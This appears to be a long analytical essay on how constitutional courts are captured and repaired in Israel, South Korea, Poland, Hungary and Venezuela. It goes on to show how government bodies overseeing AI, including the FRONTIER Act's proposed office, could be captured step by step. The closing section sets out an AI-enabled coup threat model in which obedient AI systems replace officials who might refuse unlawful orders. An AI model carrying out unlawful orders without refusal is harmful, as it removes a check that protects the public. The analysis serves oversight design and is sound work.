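In July 2023 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, barred judges from striking down government decisions for being extremely unreasonable. The vote was 64 to 0 because the opposition boycotted it. Israel has no single written constitution, and the change amended one of the Basic Laws that serve in its place. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court annulled the amendment by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the 15 judges agreed that the court could annul a Basic Law in extreme cases.

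The result depended on a minor provision of Israeli law that, as Sobreira points out, lets judges sign rulings for three months after they retire. Two of the eight judges in the majority had retired in October. Without them, the government would have won by seven votes to six.

A serious objection to the ruling is that no text gave the court the power it used. The court's defenders can answer that a simple majority can change most Basic Laws, so without some review a government could remove any limit on itself within days. The court did not need anyone else to carry out the ruling, because judges went on reviewing decisions as before. Sobreira gives much of the credit to protesters, who had defended the court for more than six months.

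The dispute then moved to appointments. In March 2025 the Knesset changed the committee that selects judges, replacing its two bar association members with lawyers chosen by politicians, but only from after the next election. Justice Minister Yariv Levin refused to recognise the court's new president, and appointments stalled. According to Shafir (2026), in *בג"ץ ידון בהרכב מלא בעתירות נגד שינוי הוועדה לבחירת שופטים*, the unfilled seats meant that 11 judges instead of 15 heard challenges to the law in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court raises concerns over biased judges after committee overhaul* reported that all 11 questioned the law.

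The Knesset's lawyers argued that greater public trust and a more diverse bench could justify lower professional standards for judges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset defends judicial appointments law in High Court filing*. Public trust does matter, because an unpopular court is easier to attack. But giving politicians more say in who sits on a court may not make people trust it more.

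Voters may settle the matter before the judges do. A bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot, with the support of Arab parties, now outnumbers Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc in parliament, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu's judicial overhaul laws*. Israel National News' *Judicial reform laws headed for repeal* (2026) reported that the Knesset voted 63 to 47 on 18 November 2026 for a bill to repeal the change to the committee.

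### South Korea, 2024 to 2025

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, 190 of its 300 members got into the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, with 200 needed. This suspended his powers until the Constitutional Court decided whether to remove him, which required six votes.

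The court had nine seats but only six judges, because the parties had not agreed on successors for three who left in October. The law required seven judges to hear a case. Like Poland's Tribunal, the court had set that rule aside, but it did so before the crisis, in an unrelated case. With only six judges, a single dissent would have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint three judges the Assembly had chosen, so the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement appointed two of the three.

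On 4 April 2025, all eight judges voted to remove Yoon, including one he had appointed. Two of them were due to leave two weeks later, which would have reduced the court to six again.

Of the court's supports, the appointment process came closest to failing. The president, the Assembly and the chief justice each choose three judges, which stopped Yoon from controlling the court but also gave an acting president a chance to obstruct it. The court's legal power was clear, because the constitution gives it the final decision on impeachments. Officials also complied in the end. Yoon's guards turned back investigators who came to arrest him in January, but a second attempt succeeded. The court's ruling removed him from office at once, and officials held an election within 60 days, which the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung won.

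Tom Ginsburg has used South Korea as an example of insurance theory. The country created its constitutional court during its move to democracy in the late 1980s, when no party could be sure of winning. Several former presidents have since gone to prison, so leaders have a strong reason to want fair judges after they leave office. But fear of prison can also tempt a president to hold on to power.

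### Pressure from the European Union

Poland's Supreme Court judges got their posts back in 2018 after a quick order from the EU's Court of Justice. Poland was less willing to obey in 2021, when the EU court told it to suspend a new disciplinary chamber that could punish judges. From that October the court fined Poland €1 million a day. Poland did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. In 2022 the Polish parliament replaced the chamber with a different one, and the following April the court halved the fine. The fine had some effect, but the government kept as much of the system as it could.

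The EU can also withhold much larger sums. Under rules in force since 2021, member governments can suspend payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget, and the accused country has no veto. In December 2022 they suspended about €6.3 billion for Hungary, while other conditions held up further funds. Hungary responded in 2023 with a law that gave more power to a council elected by judges, but the Constitutional Court kept the same members.

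That December, the Commission released about €10.2 billion to Hungary, one day before a summit where Orbán was threatening to block EU membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions on judicial independence. The European Parliament disputed this and sued the Commission. A government can bargain for withheld funds when the EU needs its vote on something else.

In February 2024, after Poland's change of government, the European Commission cleared the way for the country to receive up to €137 billion. It did so based on the new government's plans, before parliament had changed the main laws on the courts. Withholding money has won specific legal changes, but there is little sign that it can restore a captured court's independence while the government responsible stays in office. It may also influence voters. Before winning Hungary's 2026 election, Péter Magyar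 promised to bring home the country's frozen funds, though many other things also hurt Fidesz.

### Design advice and the evidence for it

Kaufman (2024) points out in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* that researchers know much more about how backsliding happens than about how to resist it. The advice from Sobreira and from Bisarya and Rogers therefore relies heavily on examples from individual countries.

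Sobreira suggests that any change to a court should take effect only in the next term, so that a president who adds seats may be adding them for a rival. Bisarya and Rogers also recommend delay. They point to the Netherlands, where a constitutional amendment needs a majority in one parliament and then two thirds in the next, and to Sweden, where ten MPs can ask for a 12-month delay to a law affecting fundamental rights. Israel's 2025 law is a test of this approach, because those who passed it lost their majority before they could use it. Delay would have helped less in Hungary, where Fidesz won the next election too.

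Another proposal is to protect the court's basic rules while no party is threatening them. In December 2024 German MPs voted 600 to 69 to put such rules in the constitution, so changing them now takes a two-thirds vote. They left the two-thirds requirement for electing judges in ordinary law, but let one chamber of parliament choose a judge if the other can't agree. A small party would find these rules very hard to change, but no hostile government has tested them. Hungary's experience suggests they would not stop a government with two thirds of the seats.

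Sobreira's most controversial proposal is that courts should annul even constitutional amendments that would destroy their independence. This has worked in Colombia and Israel. But Honduran and Bolivian judges claimed a similar power over their constitutions and used it to remove presidential term limits. In El Salvador, the judges ruled against their own dismissal and officials ignored them. Sobreira accepts that such rulings need strong public support, which no constitution can guarantee.

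There is little statistical evidence that written guarantees alone keep judges independent. *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* finds that constitutional protection for judges, such as a ban on cutting their salaries, made no significant difference to how independent they were in practice. The paper doesn't test the effect of making those guarantees harder to change or giving the opposition a say in choosing judges, so it offers little evidence on the more ambitious proposals. Its finding is also compatible with Sheets's finding that changing the rules in Hungary and Poland probably affected rulings, because removing a guarantee can do harm even though guarantees may add little where politicians ignore them.

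Bisarya and Rogers's work has a different weakness because it draws its lessons mainly from countries where backsliding happened, without systematically comparing them with countries that had similar rules and avoided it. Their advice to give the opposition a say in key appointments is sensible, and Colombia and South Korea both show the value of letting the president choose only a minority of judges. But South Korea's parties also failed to agree on appointments, which left the court three judges short at a critical time.

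The best statistical evidence links judicial independence to political competition, at least in established democracies, although researchers disagree about why competition helps. *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, by Boston, Carlson and colleagues, suggests that courts gain independence when a competitive legislature is too ineffective to act itself. If so, some courts are independent because politicians couldn't agree on how to control them.

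## How Poland, Hungary and Venezuela are trying to undo capture

When voters remove a government that has captured a constitutional court, the judges it chose usually stay. If the new government passes a law to reform the court, those judges can strike it down. The new government can wait for their terms to end, but it may lose office first. It can also bypass the court, usually by ending judges' terms early, ignoring rulings or stretching the rules on quorums, as the previous government did. Whoever wins the next election can then cite this as a precedent for doing the same.

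The Venice Commission leaves some room for restoring the rule of law by irregular means. Sadurski (2026), in *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means*, quotes his colleague on the commission, Angelika Nussberger, who says that measures to restore the rule of law should normally meet its standards themselves. She allows exceptions where obeying existing law would prolong an "unacceptable status quo". Sadurski agrees, arguing that a government can write some rules to keep power after losing an election, and that a country that follows all of them becomes a "Sisyphean democracy". This exception is open to abuse because the new government decides when to use it, and Law and Justice also thought the status quo on Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was unacceptable in 2015.

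### Poland: ignoring the Tribunal

When Donald Tusk's centrist coalition took office in December 2023, it inherited the captured Tribunal and about 2,700 judges, a third of the judiciary, whose appointments had gone through a politicised council (Wójcik 2025, *Poland's Rule-of-Law Repair*). To change any of this by law, the coalition needs the president's signature or a three-fifths vote in the Sejm to override a veto. It has well under three fifths of the seats, and both presidents since it took office, Andrzej Duda and Karol Nawrocki, have sided with Law and Justice.

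The coalition therefore began with steps that didn't need the president's signature. In March 2024 the Sejm resolved that public bodies might be acting unlawfully if they relied on rulings the Tribunal had issued in breach of the law. The government also refused to publish the Tribunal's judgments. I-CONnect's *The Rise of Illiberal Militant Constitutionalism* describes a similar move in the prosecution service. Dismissing the national prosecutor, Dariusz Barski, would have required the president's involvement, so the justice minister declared that Barski had never validly returned from retirement and so had never held the post.

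*The Rule of Law à la Carte*, by the conservative advocacy group ECLJ, accuses the European Commission of a double standard for staying silent about this. Tusk's government was certainly doing what Law and Justice had done in 2016, but the rulings suppressed then came from 12 validly elected judges, whereas some later panels included people elected to seats that were already filled. The government had a weaker case for ignoring panels without such members. It got firmer support only in December 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice found that the Tribunal as a whole was not independent.

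Other courts still have to decide whether the Constitutional Tribunal's unpublished rulings apply. On 18 November 2026 three chambers of the Supreme Court resolved that they do, according to Teraz.sk's *V Poľsku platia rozsudky Ústavného súdu aj bez zverejnenia* (2026). The Supreme Court's judges took the same position in 2016, when it helped the Tribunal against Law and Justice, but it now protects rulings by judges whom Law and Justice chose. Wójcik's list of damage includes one of the three chambers because Law and Justice added it in 2018, so judges who distrust that chamber may not follow the resolution.

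The coalition also tried ordinary legislation. In 2024 parliament passed a law barring anyone who had been a politician in the previous four years from becoming a constitutional judge. Duda sent it to the Tribunal, which blocked it the following year. The procedure was much like that of March 2016, when the Tribunal, then still independent, struck down the law that had stopped it from sitting. A court's power to review laws about itself therefore protects it even after it has been captured.

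### Eight judges and five missing oaths

The coalition weakened the Tribunal by leaving vacancies open for more than two years, and acted only when six of the 15 seats were empty. XYZ's *Constitutional Tribunal at a crossroads* reports that the coalition had struggled to find candidates willing to join a bench dominated by the other side. Nawrocki's chief of staff, Zbigniew Bogucki, called the delay a deliberate attempt to paralyse the court, according to 300Polityka's *Swearing-in Before the President Means in the President's Presence* (2026).

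| Date of election in 2026 | Judges elected | Sworn in by Nawrocki |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | 6 | 2 |
| 11 June | 1 | 1 |
| 4 September | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 3 |

Nawrocki refused to swear in four of the judges elected in March because of what he called serious flaws in the procedure for appointing them, though he swore in two others elected on the same day. On 9 April the four took their oaths in parliament instead. The chief justice, Bogdan Święczkowski, congratulated all six but gave cases only to the two Nawrocki had sworn in.

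The dispute then went to two courts, which disagreed. On 6 May the European Court of Human Rights granted an interim measure telling Poland not to keep the four judges from their duties (ECHR, *Interim measure granted concerning Poland*, 2026). Six days later the Tribunal ruled that the president has no obligation to swear in judges chosen by parliament (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges*, 2026). Judges from the Law and Justice years still had a majority on the Tribunal, so they were in effect deciding who could join and outvote them. In December 2015, before its capture, the Tribunal had held that the president did have this obligation.

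Polskie Radio reported that prosecutors had meanwhile begun to investigate whether the president's officials had helped him fail in his duty by advising him that he could lawfully refuse. Waldemar Żurek, who is both justice minister and prosecutor general, ordered the investigation. Law and Justice had merged those posts in 2016, and the investigation shows why critics objected. A minister shouldn't be able to threaten a rival's lawyers with prosecution over a disputed point of constitutional law.

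The eighth judge, Maciej Berek, gave the coalition's choices a majority, but he was also its most awkward nominee. Tusk had called him his "right-hand man", and he had left the government only the month before. Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026) points out that the coalition's own blocked law would have barred him. Tusk replied that Berek's government work had been technocratic and nonpartisan. The opposition also doubted that he had the required ten years in a legal profession.

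Apart from the oaths, the coalition needed no irregular steps to reach eight seats. It only had to wait for vacancies, which took almost three years.

In October the Venice Commission supported the coalition on the main point. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Wenecka uderza w Nawrockiego. Jednoznaczne stanowisko ws. sędziów TK* (2026) describes its non-binding opinion. According to the commission, the president must receive the oaths promptly and may not examine how parliament elected the judges. If he refuses, Poland should let judges complete the oath without him, provided they use the prescribed words, someone verifies the oath, and they address and send it to him. Berek took his oath in parliament the next day. Nawrocki's side can reply that the commission recommended allowing such oaths, which doesn't prove Polish law already allowed them.

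### The takeover of 30 October

On Friday 30 October the eight judges entered the Tribunal while riot police surrounded it. One of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month. According to *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026), she relied on a rule that puts the judge with the longest judicial experience in charge when the court's president cannot act. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal, turned his plane around. Święczkowski, who was out of Warsaw, called it a coup d'état. Korwin-Piotrowska later said the judges had picked the time when the social costs would be lowest.

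Korwin-Piotrowska is one of the five judges whom Nawrocki never swore in. Her power to suspend the chief justice depended on her taking charge as the senior judge, but whether she was a judge at all was in dispute.

The judges met on 3 November to take further decisions. A 2016 law requires two thirds of the total number of judges to be present, which is ten on a court of 15, but only eight came. One of them, Sławomir Patyra, proposed counting only the judges able to attend. He left out the two suspended leaders and Jarosław Wyrembak, whose election he considered defective, which reduced the total to 12 and the quorum to eight. The eight judges voted unanimously that they had a quorum.

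The eight judges needed all three exclusions to reach a quorum. Leaving out only the two suspended judges would have set the quorum at nine, and leaving out only Wyrembak would have kept it at ten. The Tribunal had also counted only the judges able to sit in 2016, but the president and the Sejm had caused those absences, whereas in 2026 one of the eight had suspended two of the three people excluded. Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026) instead compares the 2026 meeting with one in December 2016, when only six judges voted on candidates for the court's presidency. Law and Justice accepted that result, so its objection to eight judges is not very consistent, but that doesn't settle whether eight were enough for a quorum.

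On 26 November a three-member disciplinary panel suspended Święczkowski for 12 months for keeping five judges from hearing cases and ignoring the measure from Strasbourg. His lawyers objected that two members, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski, were not judges because Nawrocki had never sworn them in, and that the third, Magdalena Bentkowska, would be judging her own case. Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026) reports that they also complained that Korwin-Piotrowska's application named all three panel members. The complaint about Markiewicz and Taborowski is serious even if they are validly judges, because they were ruling on a man accused of obstructing them. Sochański's hearing did not take place because his panel included two judges from the Law and Justice years, and one of them had reported that he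 was on leave.

Święczkowski rejects the suspension and still claims to lead the court.

### The arguments over the takeover

The coalition argues that parliament elects the judges and the president's role is ceremonial. The constitution does not mention the oath, which comes from an ordinary statute, and the coalition says the president can't use it to cancel the judges' election. By October the coalition's judges had waited more than six months while the chief justice ignored the order from Strasbourg, and no Polish court could make him obey it.

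Nawrocki's side relies on the statute, which requires judges to take the oath *wobec* the president. His office reads this as "in his presence". Former president Duda takes a middle position. He says the president is bound by parliament's choice, but a judge can't start work without taking the oath before him. On Duda's view, Nawrocki was wrong to refuse, but the five are still not judges. The argument is coherent, but it leaves them with no remedy and would let any president keep a court short of judges indefinitely by breaking the law.

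The coalition has the better argument about the oaths, but that does not settle whether its judges could suspend the chief justice. ABC News' *What to know about the crisis around Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) quotes Maciej Nowicki of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish group that supports undoing Law and Justice's changes. He called the legal basis for the suspension doubtful and said that the police presence had inflamed both sides and might end any hope of a solution. He suggested that Poland may need to choose an entirely new bench under revised rules. That would be fairer, but the constitution gives judges nine-year terms, so ending them all early would presumably require an amendment, which would need Law and Justice's votes.

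How the new leadership runs the court will also affect how people judge the takeover. On 4 December the eight judges decided to allocate cases alphabetically and give written reasons for any exception. This limits the court president's power, which decided the contest in 2016, when a new president could admit the disputed judges. The two sides also disagree about the backlog. Korwin-Piotrowska counts 1,171 cases, while Święczkowski says that only 300 are awaiting a decision and the rest are at a preliminary stage, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026).

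Abortion may be an early test. Tusk has said that the Tribunal should address the issue because the president vetoed even a return to the earlier compromise. An improperly composed bench issued the 2020 ruling, so the judges have a legal reason to revisit it. But a prime minister who turns to a friendly court after failing to change the law is following Law and Justice's example.

### Hungary's two-thirds majority changes hands

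Hungary's new government faced none of these obstacles. On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won enough seats to amend the constitution alone. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) notes that the result closely mirrored Fidesz's victory four years earlier.

| Election | Winner's votes | Winner's seats | Runner-up's votes | Runner-up's seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, won by Fidesz | 54% | 67.8% | 37% | 28% |
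| 2026, won by Tisza | 54% | 70% | 38% | 26% |

If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have had about 107 of the 199 MPs, well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. It would have had to bargain with Fidesz over every change to the constitution or the courts.

In July parliament passed a constitutional amendment, which President Tamás Sulyok had to sign himself, ending the five-year term to which Fidesz's majority had elected him in 2024. The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law. In August the Constitutional Court refused to review the amendment. To protect its own changes to the constitution, Fidesz had barred the court in 2013 from reviewing the content of amendments, and this rule now protected the amendment that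 Tisza had passed.

Parliament then made András Baka president. Fidesz had ended his term as head of the Supreme Court in the same way in 2012. In both Baka's case and Sulyok's, a governing party wrote one person's dismissal into the constitution, where no Hungarian court could examine the reasons. The cases differ in that Baka was a judge who had criticised the government, while Sulyok held a political office.

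### The age limit for constitutional judges

Péter Polt, the former chief prosecutor, moved to the Constitutional Court in 2025 and became its president. He and three other judges left in 2026 under an age limit. The limit appears to be 70, the age at which constitutional judges had to retire until Fidesz dropped the rule in December 2013. Tisza's majority must have set the new limit, because Fidesz's parliament elected Polt for 12 years in 2025, the year he turned 70.

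An age limit of 70 is reasonable in itself, and restoring an old rule is easier to defend than inventing one. Applying it immediately to judges in the middle of their terms is harder to justify. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice objected to Hungary's early retirement of ordinary judges partly because it was so abrupt. Tisza can answer that its limit is 70 rather than 62, and that it affected four judges rather than hundreds. But if Tisza had applied the limit only to future judges, Polt could have stayed until 2037.

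The four departures removed the court's president and gave Tisza seats it could fill without Fidesz's consent, but four seats alone are not a majority on a court of 15.

### Doubts about Magyar's methods

Sadurski worries that Magyar has decided to "fight fire with fire" by turning Fidesz's two-thirds majority against it, and thinks it is not yet clear whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy. He also quotes the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller's reply that Magyar won more votes than Fidesz ever did and can credibly claim a mandate to undo Orbán's whole project. Turnout rose from 69.6 per cent in 2022 to 79 per cent, which strengthens the claim. But in 2010 Orbán also said that voters had given him a mandate for sweeping change, so we can't tell from a claimed mandate whether a government is repairing institutions or capturing them.

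Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, asks whether Magyar is about to break the rule of law while restoring it. He considers the removal of Sulyok and Polt dangerous but necessary. He adds that speed mattered because some of Hungary's frozen EU money was close to expiring and the country badly needed it. That explains why Tisza hurried to meet the EU's conditions, but it is a weaker reason for removing particular people unless they were obstructing that effort.

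A better response would be for Tisza to make a constitutional majority harder to win, as Teraz.sk reported in 2026 that it wants to do. But if Tisza fills the important posts first and raises the threshold afterwards, it will also make its own appointees harder to remove, as Fidesz did when it lengthened judges' terms after choosing the judges. Tisza could avoid this by giving the opposition a real say over the seats that are still to be filled.

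### Venezuela's agreement

Venezuela is trying to replace its judges while the same party remains in power. US forces seized Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with the Supreme Tribunal's approval.

An August 2026 agreement provides for replacing every judge on the Tribunal. A wider nominating committee than before is screening 1,066 candidates, or about 53 per seat if the court keeps its 20 seats.

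Some of them are sitting judges, however, and Runrun.es reported that most of the pro-government judges want to stay. The effort to replace every judge may therefore end with some of them being reappointed, although the constitution limits judges to a single 12-year term.

A wider committee can help by keeping unqualified loyalists off the list and making the candidates' records public. But Venezuela's National Assembly makes the final choice, and the governing party has an overwhelming majority there after most of the opposition boycotted the 2025 election. Even if the list included a few independents, the party could still pick its own candidates. The agreement would be more convincing if the opposition could veto individual names, or if each side could fill a fixed share of the seats.

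### Vetoes, consent and time

| | Poland | Hungary | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block repair | The president, and until October the Tribunal's old majority | Nobody outside Tisza while it has two thirds of parliament | The governing party, through the National Assembly |
| Have opponents agreed to the process? | No, Law and Justice calls it a coup | No, Fidesz boycotted the vote on a new judge | There is an agreement, but the governing party makes the final choice |
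| How long has capture outlasted the government responsible? | Nearly three years, and control of the court is still disputed | About three months from the election to the July amendment, though many of the old judges remain | The same party still governs |

Hungary moved fastest because Fidesz had removed most of the checks on what a two-thirds majority could do. In Poland, the president could veto laws and refuse to swear in judges, and judges' terms ended one at a time. These features slow a government trying to capture a court, but they also slowed the coalition trying to repair one, because it is hard to design a veto that works only against people with bad intentions.

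How long a repair lasts depends more on whether opponents consent to it. In Poland, Law and Justice hopes to return to power in the 2027 election. If it does, it could refuse to recognize the five judges and treat every ruling they joined as void, which is roughly how Tusk's coalition has treated the Tribunal since 2023. Hungary's changes are safer for now, but any party that wins two thirds of the seats in parliament could reverse them just as quickly.

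## How government bodies for AI oversight could be captured

AI oversight would be easier for a government to control than the courts were for Fidesz or Law and Justice. The main public bodies that test or supervise advanced AI models are offices inside the executive, and none of their heads has the secure term of a constitutional judge. Several proposed bodies would have the same weakness.

### Offices inside the executive

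British ministers created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, inside a government department and without an Act of Parliament. Its staff test the most capable AI models under access agreements with the companies. In 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and shifted its attention towards crime and national security. They may have had good reasons, but they did not need Parliament's consent, and a minister who disliked the institute's findings could redirect it just as easily.

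The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April after less than a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Sizov, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials pushed him out because he had worked for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was then in a dispute with the Trump administration. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of CAISI's parent agency then took over as acting director, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). These departures don't prove that CAISI changed its findings to please anyone, but a director who can lose the job within a week is poorly placed to resist pressure to do so.

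The administration has also used its strongest powers without relying on CAISI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. It lifted the order later that month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans.

That same month a House committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make the centre harder to close, but it would not by itself protect the director.

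The EU AI Office has much stronger legal powers. It belongs to the European Commission, which can demand documents from companies, test their general-purpose models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. No national government controls the office, so a single party would find it hard to capture. But the Commission also negotiates over trade and funding. In 2023 it released frozen funds to Hungary while Orbán was threatening a veto, and it could come under similar pressure during trade talks to enforce the rules less strictly against American companies.

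### The proposed bodies

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The House referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). This official would write rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, and license the outside organisations that assess the largest of them.

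The commerce secretary, not the under secretary, could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

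Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with similar thresholds. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government would have to go to a judge in Washington to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. After similar criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

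Hashim's concern is that a government may be unable to stop a dangerous model. But having to persuade a judge first is a strength if the concern is that a government wants to punish a company.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation, including a government power to block risky training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access) and for limits on how fast AI may help build its successors. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework backed by independent oversight within a year.

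| Body | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What it may order | Who supplies money and information | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, as set up in 2023 | Its department | Its department | Nothing binding | The department; companies by agreement | Nobody |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | Nothing binding | The department; companies by agreement | Nobody |
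| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The European Commission | Through the Commission: disclosure, tests, withdrawal of a model, fines | The EU budget; companies by law | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary | Presumably the commerce secretary | The under secretary makes rules and licenses assessors; the secretary suspends models | Congress, which the bill does not commit to any sum; companies by law | Frontier developers |
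| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators register themselves | No licence to revoke | Evaluators only report; a judge can halt a model | Companies may pay evaluators | The developer, once a judge rules |
| Amodei's outline | A future law would decide | A future law would decide | A halt to risky training | A future law would decide | Frontier developers |
| UN framework | Member states would decide | Member states would decide | Whatever states agree to | Member states | States, and companies only if states make them |

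The UN framework would depend on governments for all its support, including compliance with its decisions. In 2002 the United States persuaded other member states of the OPCW, the body that inspects chemical weapons sites, to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, midway through his term. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back. An AI inspectorate would be even easier to pressure if most frontier developers were based in one or two countries, because those countries could refuse it access.

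### Capturing the FRONTIER Act's office, move by move

Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and a later administration wants to leave friendly developers alone and keep hostile ones in line.

Capture would start with the under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The Senate must approve Commerce's other under secretaries, but the secretary of commerce could fill this position alone. The bill gives the under secretary no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* courts might not uphold such protection.

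An administration could also keep the new office small without cutting any funding, because the FRONTIER Act authorises no sum for it and the registration fees it collects may cover only the cost of registration. A small office would miss its deadlines, since the main rules are due within 180 days. An earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale.

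The under secretary could also stop outside assessments from starting. The largest developers must hire a licensed assessor, but the deadline is at least a year after the under secretary first licenses one with room for the work. If the under secretary licenses no one, the duty never begins. President Duda similarly kept judges off Poland's constitutional court by refusing to swear them in. A rejected applicant could sue, but the developers would go without assessments during the case.

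The under secretary can get rid of a critical assessor that already has a licence. The bill requires the under secretary to revoke a licence on several grounds, including that new technology has made the assessor's methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that an official could say this about almost any assessor. Expert panels would advise on licences but couldn't block a decision.

Friendly companies could escape the rules altogether. The bill's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The under secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If a friendly developer has spent $15 billion and its rivals have each spent more than $30 billion, raising the spending threshold to $20 billion would free only the friendly one. The bill says thresholds must follow the level of risk, and a court could enforce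 that. If the change survived, a later under secretary would seem to need Congress to reverse it.

The secretary could use an emergency order against a company that is out of favour. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, and the secretary can issue it over the under secretary's objection. The company may ask for a hearing, but the secretary chooses the hearing officer and has 30 days to decide, and the order can last a week after that. A company that asks for a hearing on the first day could therefore lose its model for 37 days, and one that doesn't ask could lose it for 45.

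Courts may not review a provisional order until a final order is issued, except on claims that the law or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The secretary would avoid ordinary judicial review by letting the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. A company that said the order was punishment for its politics might never get a ruling on whether its model had been dangerous.

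State attorneys general can also sue developers, but not over violations for which the US attorney general has already sued, so a slow federal lawsuit would block them for as long as it lasted. The bill also bars states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. Amodei takes a different view. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas". Letting states do so would leave other bodies working if an administration captured the federal one.

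The bill also has some real defences. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office stresses that the secretary must justify an order at the hearing, that final orders expire after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding, and that courts can review them. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. Assessors would send their reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version, so an under secretary could not simply suppress an unfavourable report.

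Companies would also be better off in one way than Anthropic was in June 2026. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the bill. But an administration could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as export control.

Congress could close most of these gaps with small changes. It could require Senate confirmation, start the assessment duty on a fixed date, let thresholds move in both directions, and give a judge a few days to confirm each provisional order. These changes wouldn't stop a government that controlled both Congress and the courts, but each would make it act more openly.

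### What AI changes

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove an old limit on power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems that obey one leader do these people's jobs, the leader no longer needs their cooperation.

Ordinary people have mattered a great deal to courts and watchdogs, by helping them and by refusing to go along with their capture. Malawi's soldiers protected its judges, and Venezuelan volunteers collected the tally sheets that exposed a false election result. But El Salvador's police obeyed the judges whom Bukele's allies had installed.

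Replacing officials with obedient AI systems could make an unlawful order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order needs 50 officials, each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to expose or stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent. If AI systems replace 45 of the officials, the chance rises to 0.95 to the power of 5, or about 77 per cent. The difference may be smaller in practice, because officials influence one another and one refusal is often not enough to stop an order.

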